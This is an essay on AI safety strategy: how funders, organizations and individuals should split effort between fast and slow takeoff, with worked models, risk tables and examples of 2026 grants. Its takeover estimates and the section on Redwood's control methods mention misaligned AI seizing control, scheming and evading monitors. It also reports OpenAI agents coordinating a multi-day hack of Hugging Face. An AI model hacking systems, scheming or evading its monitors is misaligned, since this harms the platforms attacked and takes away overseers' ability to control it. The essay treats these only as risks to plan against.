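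The growth model transfers least well. Until takeoff starts, nobody knows which kind it will be, so work on fast and slow takeoff has the same number of years to attract followers. The extra effort in a slow takeoff would come later, mostly from people reacting to events. If they would have joined anyway, today's work doesn't attract more effort, and the direct-value model is the better guide. But if they use methods and draft rules that the safety field has already prepared, a little early work could influence a great deal of later effort, as in the growth model. Funders should probably judge this project by project, since newcomers can take over a draft law much more easily than an unpublished line of research.

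The models also treat each scenario's probability as fixed, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn against choosing an overall strategy on the assumption that takeoff will be fast, because the strategy may itself change takeoff speed. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 40% in a fast takeoff and 70% in a slow one. Moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow raises the overall chance by 0.3 points. At 30% credence in fast takeoff, improving the odds within a fast takeoff by one point has the same effect. A technical researcher with no influence over takeoff speed can reasonably ignore the option of changing it, but a lobbyist, who may have some influence, should consider it.

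### What is survival worth in each scenario?

Cotton-Barratt's comparison treats averting a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought questions this in its January 2026 note, which separates two ways of improving the long-term future:

- takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover
- trajectory impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

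AI takeover here means AI systems seizing control from people. Preventing a coup by a few people who control powerful AI counts as trajectory impact, as does helping society reason better.

The note estimates the value of a future without takeover by assuming that nearly all of the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, then multiplying the chances of avoiding various ways of missing such a future. Two contributors, Mia and Will, gave separate figures for full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. The chance in each row is conditional on avoiding the failures in the rows above.

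| Chance of | 2027 (Mia / Will) | 2035 (Mia / Will) | 2045 (Mia / Will) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
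| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

On these estimates, a future without takeover is worth about 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027. Forethought also puts the 2035 value 55–90% above the 2045 value, but the 90% seems to come from an error. The note gives Mia's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the inputs multiply to 0.16, which lowers the 90% to about 75%.

The main reason for the lower value in 2027 is a greater risk that a handful of people take control, and in 2045 it is the greater influence of authoritarian governments, particularly China's. Neither contributor trusts the numbers much. They had expected longer timelines to look better, and they say they could easily have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model or on another day.

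By these estimates, a researcher who can cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world has more leverage working on 2027 only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Leverage leaves out how likely each scenario is, so any decision also has to account for probability. Someone who thinks the 2035 world is twice as likely as the 2027 world, and success in it 40% more valuable, would have to reduce risk 2.8 times as much in the 2027 world to justify concentrating on it.

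Forethought expects talent to be scarcer than funding in the 2027 world, so it thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well pass the leverage threshold. Funders probably don't, and their money can grow over a longer timeline. A major source of safety funding is the effective altruism community, a network of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. It has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and at those rates its resources would grow two- to sixfold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035. Governments and other donors would also be spending more by then, which lowers the value of each extra dollar, but Forethought still advises funders to concentrate on dates nearer 2035.

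Forethought tentatively suggests that people working on trajectory impact focus instead on 2045. Their work helps only if there is no takeover, and Forethought thinks avoiding takeover is more likely on longer timelines. It can't tell whether the achievable improvement grows or shrinks with time.

All of these comparisons mix the effects of takeoff speed with those of things that tend to accompany it. Mia's figures for concentration of power are broken down by country, so these effects can be partly separated. If the United States gains a decisive lead, the risk of a coup there is 22% in the 2027 world and 10% in the 2035 world, partly because takeoff would probably be slower in 2035. Changing only this risk, and keeping the 2027 odds on which country leads, raises the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power from 76% to about 87%, and raises the value of the future by about 13%.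 Speed presumably affects the other rows too, but a funder who attributed the whole 30–50% to slow takeoff would be including changes that come with the later date.

### Scenarios defined by political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts scenarios by how much effort governments and companies are willing to make, and so by how much time they set aside for safety. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for a slow, controlled takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a similar future. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and uses it to work on alignment. In Plan D, a small team inside the company works with limited compute and almost no institutional support. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort,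 and the main task is to build political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so each percentage point of probability moved from E to A lowers total risk by 0.68 points. Even so, Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D rather than putting everything into reaching Plan A, and stresses the importance of AI company staff and leaders. The marginal value of work under each plan helps explain this. Further safety work under Plan A can remove at most seven points of risk, and the plan depends on agreements between governments that a small field may have little power to bring about. Plan E carries much more risk, but almost nobody would be in a position to use the research. Plans C and D combine substantial risk with at least a few people who would act on good advice.

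Even Plan C leaves a high risk of AI takeover. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a later strategy for a company in this position, assuming it has a lead of 1 to 12 months and managers who would make considerable sacrifices to slow down for several months. It still describes takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome.

A company's lead over its rivals is different from the length of takeoff. Two companies could each expect a two-year takeoff while one leads its closest rival by a month and the other by nine months. Only the company with the nine-month lead would have much time to stop and do safety work, but a funder who sorts projects only by takeoff speed would treat the two cases alike. For work inside companies, the size of the lead may be a better guide than takeoff speed, and it depends on competitors and governments as well as on the technology.

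### Dividing compute inside one lab

Most of these models leave open what a company should give up for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute between capability research (making stronger AI), safety research and serving customers, starting with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. In the model, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

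Taking compute from customers reduces the services they receive but delays no milestone. Taking it from capability research slows the takeoff, which gives safety researchers longer to learn but also makes customers wait for better models. Which source is better depends largely on what happens to the capability-research compute once takeoff is over. If more than about 63.5% of all compute can then serve customers, delay sacrifices a lot of value, and the compute for extra safety work should come from customers. Below that threshold, some should also come from capability research.

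With a fixed limit on lost customer services, devoting a constant 14.8% of compute to safety research, taken from customer services, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of that compute early cuts the probability to 51%, because early knowledge protects more of the takeoff. Returns diminish quickly, since half of the lab's normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute. In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), moving every chip into safety research multiplies the safety share of compute by 20 but the rate of safety learning by only about 2.7.

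Gan also tests a 36-month takeoff, resetting the model so that full speed still carries a 75% risk. The dividing line moves only from 63.5% to 60.9%, so the advice on where to take compute from stays the same. But the best schedule that takes compute only from customers now cuts the risk to 25%, compared with 51% in the 18-month takeoff, mainly because safety knowledge builds up month by month and there are twice as many months.

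This seems to contradict the advice to concentrate on fast takeoff, but the models make different assumptions about how safety effort responds to takeoff speed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect outsiders to put much more effort into safety during a slow takeoff, so an extra researcher would add less. In Gan's model, the lab devotes 5% of its compute to safety at either speed unless a regulator intervenes, and the danger without intervention is the same in both cases. If companies respond to a slow takeoff by doing much more safety work, the result will be closer to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. If competition keeps safety effort flat, a regulator or a safety team has more to gain in a slow takeoff.

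Gan's advice on whether capability research or customers should give up resources can change for reasons unrelated to takeoff length. If capability research takes more than about 64% of a lab's compute, slowing that research sacrifices less than taking from customers, regardless of what customers can use. According to its accounts, Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 on uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure includes free users and some safety work.

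### Which inputs reverse the answer

In the example at the start of this section, the funder gave 70 of its 100 units to fast takeoff. Varying one input at a time shows how much each must change before the split becomes even. Beyond that point, most of the money goes to slow takeoff.

| Input | Starting value | Value at which the split is even |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in fast takeoff | 30% | 23% |
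| Tractability in fast takeoff, relative to slow | 1 | 0.71 |
| Value at stake in slow takeoff, relative to fast | 1 | 1.41 |
| Others' effort on slow takeoff | 180 | 113 |
| Others' effort on fast takeoff | 20 | 49 |

None of these changes is large compared with the disagreements in this field. Davidson measures takeoff in two ways, which put the chance of a fast one at about 25% and 10%. The funder would give fast takeoff 55 units under the first and 10 units under the second. A value premium of 41% is within the range Forethought found between 2035 and 2027, although only part of that premium comes from takeoff speed. The curve matters as much as any of the inputs. If ten times the effort does twice the good, as Karnofsky guessed, the split is already almost even.

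Funders can improve some of these estimates more than others. Counting the people and money now devoted to each scenario is tedious but possible, and a survey of companies and governments could at least show what they plan to do in a slow takeoff, but neither method can measure the value of the future. A funder who wants better numbers should probably start by improving the estimates of other people's effort, because a few months' work could remove errors large enough to reverse the decision.

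The model assigns each unit of work to either fast or slow takeoff, but much safety research helps in both, which makes the count difficult. Suppose the 180 units that others spend on slow takeoff do a quarter as much good in a fast one. That adds the equivalent of 45 units to outside work on fast takeoff, raising the total from 20 to 65. The funder's best contribution to fast takeoff then drops from 70 units to about 38. A funder relying on a survey that sorted every project under a single heading would miss this overlap and put most of the money into the wrong scenario.

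Overlap also complicates the choice of what to fund. CFG, a European think tank, selected twenty policy options in *AI preparedness* because each performs well across five AI scenarios. That is a sensible test for a government that has to prepare for all five, but a funder needs to know how each option compares with the best specialized work and how short of effort each scenario is. If the last unit spent on either takeoff does the same expected good, a project that is 60% as good as specialized work in both passes the test from the previous section, since 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1. But if outsiders were going to supply 2,000 units for a slow takeoff instead of 180, the funder would put its whole budget into fast takeoff, and a further unit there would still do about seven times as much good as one spent on slow. The general-purpose project would then be worth 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.14, or about 0.68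 of a unit of specialized work on fast takeoff, so the funder should turn it down.

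## Which organizations suit sudden and gradual takeoff

A funder that has decided how much effort each takeoff should get still has to decide who should supply it. Suppose a lab's internal safety team does 10 units of good if it prepares for a fast takeoff and one occurs, and 4 if it prepares for a slow takeoff and one occurs. For a field-building group, which recruits and trains new researchers, the figures are 2 and 3. The lab team is better at both jobs, but if the field wants to cover both takeoffs, the lab team should prepare for the fast one and the field-building group for the slow one.

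The lab team gives up 2.5 units of fast-takeoff work for each unit of slow-takeoff work it does (10 ÷ 4). The field-building group gives up only two thirds of a unit (2 ÷ 3), so it has a comparative advantage in slow-takeoff work. With a 30% credence in fast takeoff, the four possible assignments compare as follows.

| Assignment | Good done in a fast takeoff | Good done in a slow takeoff | Expected good |
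|---|---|---|---|
| Both prepare for fast | 12 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Both prepare for slow | 0 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Lab team fast, field-builders slow | 10 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Lab team slow, field-builders fast | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |

With constant returns, dividing the work this way is best when credence in fast takeoff is between about 29% and 60%. Below that range, both organizations should prepare for slow takeoff, and above it, both should prepare for fast takeoff. If the good done in each takeoff grows only with the square root of the units supplied, the range widens to between 22% and 85%. Assigning the lab team to slow takeoff and the field-builders to fast takeoff is not the best plan at any credence.

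### Five traits that affect an organization's fit

Nobody has figures like these for real organizations, but some of their traits give a rough idea. One is access to the strongest AI models. If a lab uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, outside researchers are almost half a takeoff behind in a nine-month takeoff, while the same delay hardly matters in a nine-year one. Leading labs already do most of the safety research on the largest models, according to *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a call for proposals from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. Resolution, a nonprofit that began work on the theory of alignment in 2026, expects labs to withhold some of their best models for long periods and perhaps to refuse them to outside groups with weak security.

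How long an organization takes to produce anything useful also matters more in a short takeoff. MATS, a nonprofit that trains safety researchers, set a September 2026 application deadline for a programme that runs from January to April 2027. MATS reports that about 75% of its fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months. Someone who applied at the deadline and went straight into the extension would finish 13 to 19 months after applying. A nine-month takeoff that began in October 2026 would be over by then.

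An organization that can change its plans quickly has less need to guess the speed of takeoff correctly. One that needs six months to redirect its staff loses two thirds of a nine-month takeoff but only an eighteenth of a nine-year one. A small research group might drop a project within a week, whereas a university group has grants tied to particular proposals and students halfway through their theses.

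Some work also has to be done in sequence. If a project needs four six-month experiments, each designed from the results of the one before, it takes two years however many people join. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the tools for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results limit how much effort a project can absorb at once. Teams of AI agents could raise that limit, and faster experiments would shorten each step, but a funder can't count on either before takeoff begins. Cotra, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, recommends concentrating beforehand on work that inherently takes a long time. Once AI is automating AI research, labs could redirect much of the AI labour from speeding up AI to protecting people from it.

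Organizations take a long time to earn governments' trust, but that trust can be useful within hours. In a sudden takeoff, officials will probably call people they already trust, so an organization with good contacts has an advantage that a newcomer can't acquire in time. In a gradual takeoff, newcomers have time to build such contacts.

### Applying the traits

The ratings below are inferences about typical organizations, and individual ones differ a good deal.

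| Organization | Access to frontier models | Time before results | Ability to change plans | Dependence on sequence | Standing with governments | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab safety team | High | Weeks to months | High, if managers agree | Low to medium | Medium | Fast |
| Independent research group | Medium | Months | High | Medium | Low to medium | Either |
| Theory institute | Low | Years | Medium | High | Low | Slow, or a fast takeoff that starts late |
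| Evaluator | High, if labs agree | Weeks to months | Medium | Low | Medium to high | Either |
| Academic group | Low | Years | Low | High | Medium | Slow |
| Government institute | Medium to high | Months to years | Low to medium | Medium | High | Slow, but useful in a fast one if already trusted |
| Advocacy group | Low | Months to years | High | Medium | Varies widely | Slow |
| Field-builder | Low | One year or more | Low once a cohort starts | High | Low | Slow |

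Many organizations belong in more than one row. FAR.AI, an independent research group, planned to use the commitments announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) to expand both its research and its field-building. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studies AI systems itself and also set up the Alignment Project, which awarded its first 60 grants from a £27 million fund. The grants help academics and nonprofits do slower work that the institute might not manage alone.

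Lab teams seem well suited to a fast takeoff, but their access to models doesn't make them good at every kind of research. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, said on joining OpenAI that a lab was the best place to work on AI safety (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). Resolution decided against joining a lab because it believes that safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, mostly experimental, and that people who arrive with other plans get drawn into urgent work. It also wants to be free to raise the alarm if it finds only obstacles to alignment. Schmidt Sciences says companies have weaker commercial reasons to fund basic safety science, particularly when the benefits are distant or go to everyone.

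Labs sometimes pay others to do work that the labs are less suited to. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI gives the Alignment Project $7.5 million and says it wants to support independent research and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier labs. This fits the principle of comparative advantage, because an OpenAI researcher who works on pure theory gives up time with models that few others can study, while a university mathematician does not.

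Evaluators and government institutes depend a good deal on arrangements made before takeoff. An evaluator with an office inside a lab and permission to test unreleased models could be among the most useful organizations in a nine-month takeoff. Without that agreement, it might spend the nine months negotiating one. A government institute is slower to hire and change course than most nonprofits, but its director may be able to reach a minister the same day. Advocacy groups can change their message quickly, but legislatures take longer to pass laws, so these groups are mostly useful in a slow takeoff or in the years before a fast one.

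### How takeoff speed changes the job

Takeoff speed affects both what counts as good safety research and who should do it. As Shlegeris argued in 2022, safety researchers preparing for a fast takeoff can simply try to solve technical problems, while those preparing for a slow one also have to predict what company researchers will do without them.

One of Shlegeris's examples was "debate", a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge their answers. Shlegeris had come to expect companies to use simple versions of it without encouragement. On this view, a safety researcher preparing for a slow takeoff can add more by finding where the simple versions fail. That requires understanding how companies work well, so people with experience inside labs may be valuable in a slow takeoff too, even if a lab is not the best place for them.

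One reader objected that companies fix the problems customers notice and, in doing so, train AI systems to hide the others, so the danger may never look much more obvious than it does now. Shlegeris replied that people will notice when a widely used system is slightly misaligned, and that small catastrophes would make the risk plainer. The objector answered that companies would keep adjusting their systems until the visible problems stopped, leaving the invisible ones. Another reader doubted that industrial work would help with superintelligence at all, because engineers could make a self-driving car behave with a thousand ad hoc patches and learn little that carries over.

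In Shlegeris's account of fast takeoff, people worried about catastrophe do most of the alignment research. One reader objected that, by most reasonable definitions, other people already do most of it. Much of this dispute is about whether "alignment research" includes making today's products follow instructions, or only methods that might still work on far more capable systems.

The most important objection for choosing organizations is that the necessary research may take longer than takeoff. If takeoff lasts N years and the research takes N + 1, starting when takeoff begins is too late, even if N is large. New ideas also take time to reach everyone who has enough compute to build a dangerous system. A theory institute may therefore need to start now even if its funder is certain that takeoff will be slow. Shlegeris's advice still helps in choosing between projects of similar length, where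 the one that companies are less likely to do themselves usually adds more.

### The "anytime" approach as a lab's own hedge

The "anytime" approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also lets a lab hedge between takeoffs. Google DeepMind thinks powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it concentrates on safety measures its engineers can easily add to how they build models today. Some other approaches offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

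Google DeepMind also considers it plausible that AI will speed up its own improvement, leaving people very little time to notice and fix new problems. It responds by letting AI take on more of the safety work. This approach relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that AI's general capabilities won't jump far unless inputs such as compute and research effort also rise a lot. Progress can still be very rapid under this assumption. For example, AI labour might cut the gap between model generations from a year to a month while the step in capability stays the same. The lab could still test its safety measures on a system only somewhat stronger than the last, but it would have only a month to do so.

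The approach would cope much less well with a single leap from chatbots to AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete. Google DeepMind thinks a major unforeseen problem would then be very likely. The approach therefore suits early or late arrival and fast or slow takeoff, as long as capabilities rise in small enough steps. It also means less work on methods that need many years. Google DeepMind thinks this tradeoff is right for a developer's main approach, but also recommends investing in slower research, including agent foundations (the theory of how rational agents reason and act) and formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check how software behaves). A theory institute gives up less than a lab by doing this slower research.

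A lab's hedge also protects mainly against the lab's own systems. Google DeepMind acknowledges that if only one developer blocks dangerous uses, attackers can switch to another developer's AI. That weakness probably matters more in a gradual takeoff, because more companies have time to build dangerous systems.

### What four grants from 2026 need to pay off

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving describes four large commitments to safety organizations. Its reasons for making bigger grants more quickly include its confidence in particular teams and the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon. It doesn't say which takeoff speed any of the grants assumes, so the judgements about speed below are inferred from each organization's plans.

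The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to July, a month after the organization was set up. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base amount, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much compute the work needs. Making about a third of the grant conditional gives the funder some protection if Resolution grows more slowly than it hopes.

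Resolution is looking for reasons to be confident, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that alignment observed in tests will hold in other situations. It plans to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once and to automate much of the research. Its founders chose a single large organization partly because they take seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. Separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months would do so only four to six times in two or three years.

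Even so, Resolution aims to reach 40 to 80 staff only by about mid-2028, two years after its launch. A nine-month takeoff starting in early 2027 would probably end before it reached that size. If takeoff began in 2030, the theory might be ready however fast the takeoff was, so the starting date probably matters more than the length. A long takeoff would still help, because AI systems would have more time to do useful mathematics before becoming too capable for people to check. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even with AI systems that aren't scheming against them.

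The grant also takes some experts away from the British government, which could have called on them in a fast takeoff. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and other members of the institute's alignment team. They gain freedom to choose their research. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it doesn't plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring, so field-builders will have to train them.

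Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) is a smaller investment in theory, with an initial $10 million. It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, according to Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026). The first full research semester begins in January 2027. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that Tsimerman treats the work as a race. The institute will publish through blogs and lecture notes when peer review would take too long. Retraining professors is much quicker than waiting for doctoral students to graduate, but the professors will spend part of the semester learning existing theories, and MATS warns its own fellows that theory usually takes longer than experiments to produce results. MAISI therefore seems to need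 either a slow takeoff or several years before a fast one.

Redwood Research, an independent group, is in a better position to help in a fast takeoff. It helped pioneer AI control, a set of methods for preventing serious harm even if an AI system is misaligned, such as monitoring what the system does. Labs can adopt these methods before anyone has solved alignment, and Google DeepMind's anytime approach includes them among its defences. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years to expand Redwood's work. That funding would help in a fast takeoff only if labs were already using the methods when it began. The methods would be more useful if AI spent a long time able to do valuable research but not yet able to evade its monitors.

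Redwood's work could also be useful in a slow takeoff, when there are more failures to learn from. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident supports Shlegeris's expectation that some alignment problems will become visible before superintelligence. It provides little evidence about problems that cause no obvious damage, which were the objector's main concern.

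Epoch AI, which publishes data and research on AI progress, has a three-year, $68 million funding renewal and is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving values it as a public source of facts about where AI is heading. Such facts help only if someone has time to act on them, so most of the benefit probably comes during a slow takeoff or in the years before a fast one. Epoch AI has good standing with governments, having advised the EU AI Office in 2026, but it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, so officials in a hurry would need to get their plans elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Support Us* says it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks so that gains would let it do more when its work matters most. In a nine-month takeoff, it might struggle to spend those gains before the takeoff was over.

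Of the four, only Redwood looks likely to do much good in a nine-month takeoff that starts in 2027. Coefficient Giving approved MAISI's grant 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's grant was confirmed within six weeks, but neither organization could hire or train people that quickly. Coefficient Giving gives a reason for moving fast that also applies to slower takeoffs. It thinks money organizations receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to grow.

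### Coefficient Giving's short-timelines team

In 2025, Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The team both researches new initiatives and carries them out, according to her staff profile. The funder's other AI teams specialize by subject and hedge across timelines. Coefficient Giving says the two arrangements complement each other, and that most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

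The division is by arrival date, and neither description mentions takeoff speed, so Zabel's team is not a fast-takeoff team. If takeoff started early but lasted for years, the team might do better to support institutions that can learn and adapt during that time than to spend everything on emergency measures. A sudden takeoff that starts late is easier to overlook, because it falls outside the short-timelines team's responsibilities and a subject team that associates long timelines with slow takeoff might not prepare for it either.

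Comparative advantage can guide a funder only when there are organizations to choose between. In a recruitment notice, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team writes that most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project devoted to them. Examples include technology for verifying international AI treaties and software that would help companies detect and block attempts to steal their models. Verification technology mainly suits a gradual takeoff, because governments would first have to negotiate a treaty. Software that prevents theft could help in either kind of takeoff, provided that labs install it beforehand.

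To fill such gaps, Coefficient Giving sometimes designs an organization, finds a suitable founder and persuades them to take the money. This takes much more staff time than judging applications, and the funder says staff time is already the main limit on its impact. If it can create only a few organizations a year, it has reason to start with those that would be useful in a fast takeoff, since the other gaps can wait longer.

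## Whether individuals should specialize or hedge

A foundation can fund work on both sudden and gradual takeoff, but most people have only one career at a time. They can specialize by choosing the path that would do the most good in one kind of takeoff, even if it achieves little in another, or hedge by choosing a path that has some value in each. A computer science graduate, for instance, might join a team that builds monitoring tools for today's AI systems, start a doctorate, or look for a research job with good training.

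### Kidd's procedure for choosing a plan

Ryan Kidd, who advises people entering the field, describes a way to choose in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023). Many newcomers come to believe that AGI is close and immediately drop everything for projects that might pay off quickly, though they may lack the experience to contribute much. Kidd suggests four steps:

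1. Write down a credence for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write the plan you would follow if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the probability of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by the credence in its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

"Argmax" means the option with the highest value. The tilde means "approximately", because Kidd thinks risk-averse people should perhaps blend their plans so that they achieve something whichever year AGI arrives. Some may also insist on a minimum impact if it arrives in 2027. Kidd warns against adjusting credences to justify a plan one already prefers.

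The same steps work for takeoff speeds, but a person should also write down when takeoff might start. Someone would have time to finish a doctorate before a sudden takeoff in 2035, but not before one that starts next year. Estimating each plan's value in every scenario also helps, since a plan made for one may do some good in the others.

### Three plans and two forecasts

Suppose takeoff will start within a few years and could be sudden, intermediate or gradual. A newcomer can sprint (start useful work at once), invest (spend several years on skills and credentials) or hedge (take a job that offers some of both). The invented figures below show how much good each plan would do.

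| Plan | Sudden takeoff | Intermediate takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Invest | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Hedge | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The best plan depends on which forecast the newcomer believes.

| Credence in sudden / intermediate / gradual | Sprint | Invest | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 40% / 30% | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 3.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 45% / 35% / 20% (the average) | 3.15 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

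Investing is the best plan under the first forecast, and sprinting is best under the second. A newcomer who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be right should average them, which makes hedging narrowly the best plan. As credences shift from the first forecast to the second, hedging is best only while credence in a sudden takeoff is between about 42% and 46%. Its main attraction is that it loses at most 0.7 units compared with the best plan, whichever forecast is right, whereas investing loses 1.7 if the second is right and sprinting loses 1.4 if the first is right.

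Finding out which forecast to believe would be worth more than choosing well between the plans. A newcomer who found out before choosing a plan would expect 3.85 units (the average of 4.0 and 3.7), compared with 3.2 from hedging. One reader of Kidd's post makes the related point that revisiting a plan often is little use if the plan produces no new evidence. Learning about one's own abilities can help as much as learning about AI. For example, a three-month research project can show someone whether they are good at research before they commit to a doctorate.

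Splitting time evenly between sprinting and investing is also a poor hedge. It would do 2.5, 3 and 4.5 units in the three takeoffs, and its expected value could never exceed that of the better pure plan. A good hedge is a job in which people learn a lot by doing useful work. Dividing attention between two subjects may be worse than this calculation implies. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that researchers' papers received about 25% more citations when their work was one standard deviation more specialized, although the gain shrank later in their careers. Citations are a poor measure of good done, but the result is a reason to be wary of a hedge that requires becoming expert in two fields.

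### Delaney's reasons for planning around early or late AI

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) lists reasons to concentrate on an early or a late arrival of AI. It covers timelines, so the last column below is an inference about how far each reason applies to takeoff speed.

| Favours | Reason | Does it apply to takeoff speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Fewer people will have had a chance to work on safety | Yes, if a gradual takeoff would draw in many more people |
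| Early | Today's companies, methods and politics are a better guide to what will happen | Partly, since both kinds of takeoff could start in the same world |
| Early | If catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the danger may lie in unusually early arrivals | Yes, if sudden takeoffs are more dangerous |
| Early | Moving from short-term to long-term plans is easier than the reverse | Yes, because a gradual takeoff leaves time to move |
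| Late | People who are now junior will have more influence | Yes, if takeoff lasts long enough for promotions |
| Late | Some treaties and movements need many steps or years of growth | Yes |
| Late | A later US administration may be more open to regulation | Only if the takeoff runs past an election |
| Late | If catastrophe is very likely, most of the hope may lie in late arrivals | Yes, if gradual takeoffs are safer |
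| Late | More time to prepare may allow a much better future, though China is also more likely to lead | Mostly, but the point about China is about dates |

Two of these reasons favor opposite choices depending on how likely catastrophe is. Delaney refers to a model in which the chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort grows. A small amount of extra effort then raises p in proportion to p × (1 − p), so it helps most when the odds are even. If the chance of success is 90% in a gradual takeoff and 50% in a sudden one, extra effort helps 2.8 times as much in the sudden takeoff. If the chances are 50% and 5%, it helps over five times as much in the gradual one. Two people who agree on how likely each takeoff is can therefore choose different careers if one is more pessimistic about success.

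Delaney finds slightly stronger reasons to plan for AI arriving early than late, and suggests that people plan around the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic because, in theory, a plan's value depends on every possible arrival date.

It is more useful to advise people in a field to specialize differently, even when their credences are identical. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very early arrival, and high-school students on later dates. In the three-plan example, suppose a lab researcher would do 12 units of good in a sudden takeoff by sprinting and 6 by hedging, with the other figures unchanged. Sprinting is then best even on the first forecast, with 4.7 expected units against 4.2 for hedging and 4.0 for investing. A high-school student might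 do only 1 unit in a sudden takeoff by either sprinting or hedging. Investing is then best even on the second forecast, with 2.0 expected units against 1.9 for hedging and 1.3 for sprinting.

### When is it worth training first?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their work. *How to get good at something useful*, part of its career guide, uses "career capital" to mean anything that puts someone in a better position to help later. This includes skills, connections, credentials, character and "runway", which is how long a person could live comfortably without an income.

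If every year matters equally, spending y years of an H-year horizon on training pays off when it raises later output by more than

y / (H − y).

Someone who spends one year out of five building skills has to become more than 25% more productive in the remaining four to get more done overall. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a year that makes someone 30% more productive for the next four, which produces 5.2 years' worth of work instead of 5. A three-month course has to raise productivity by only about 5% over the rest of the five years.

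Takeoff speed affects how long a person can expect to do useful work. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* that a person's horizon should depend on when they can do the most good, which may not be when AGI arrives. In a slow takeoff, there could still be useful work 10 or 15 years after AGI. Suppose AGI is four years away. If a sudden takeoff ends the useful work a year later, a four-year doctorate has to make someone more than five times as productive to be worthwhile. If the work continues for ten years after AGI, the doctorate has to make them only a little over 40% more productive.

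Years are unlikely to matter equally, though. *Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 essay, considers a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and makes a person 40% more effective until the end of 2036. It uses a rough estimate from Greenblatt that 15% of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. A student misses the 15 points and gains 40% of 45, or 18 points, so the degree is worthwhile. The essay then counts work before 2029 three times as much, because fewer people are doing it and the problems are easier to see. This raises the loss to 45 points, so the degree is no longer worthwhile.

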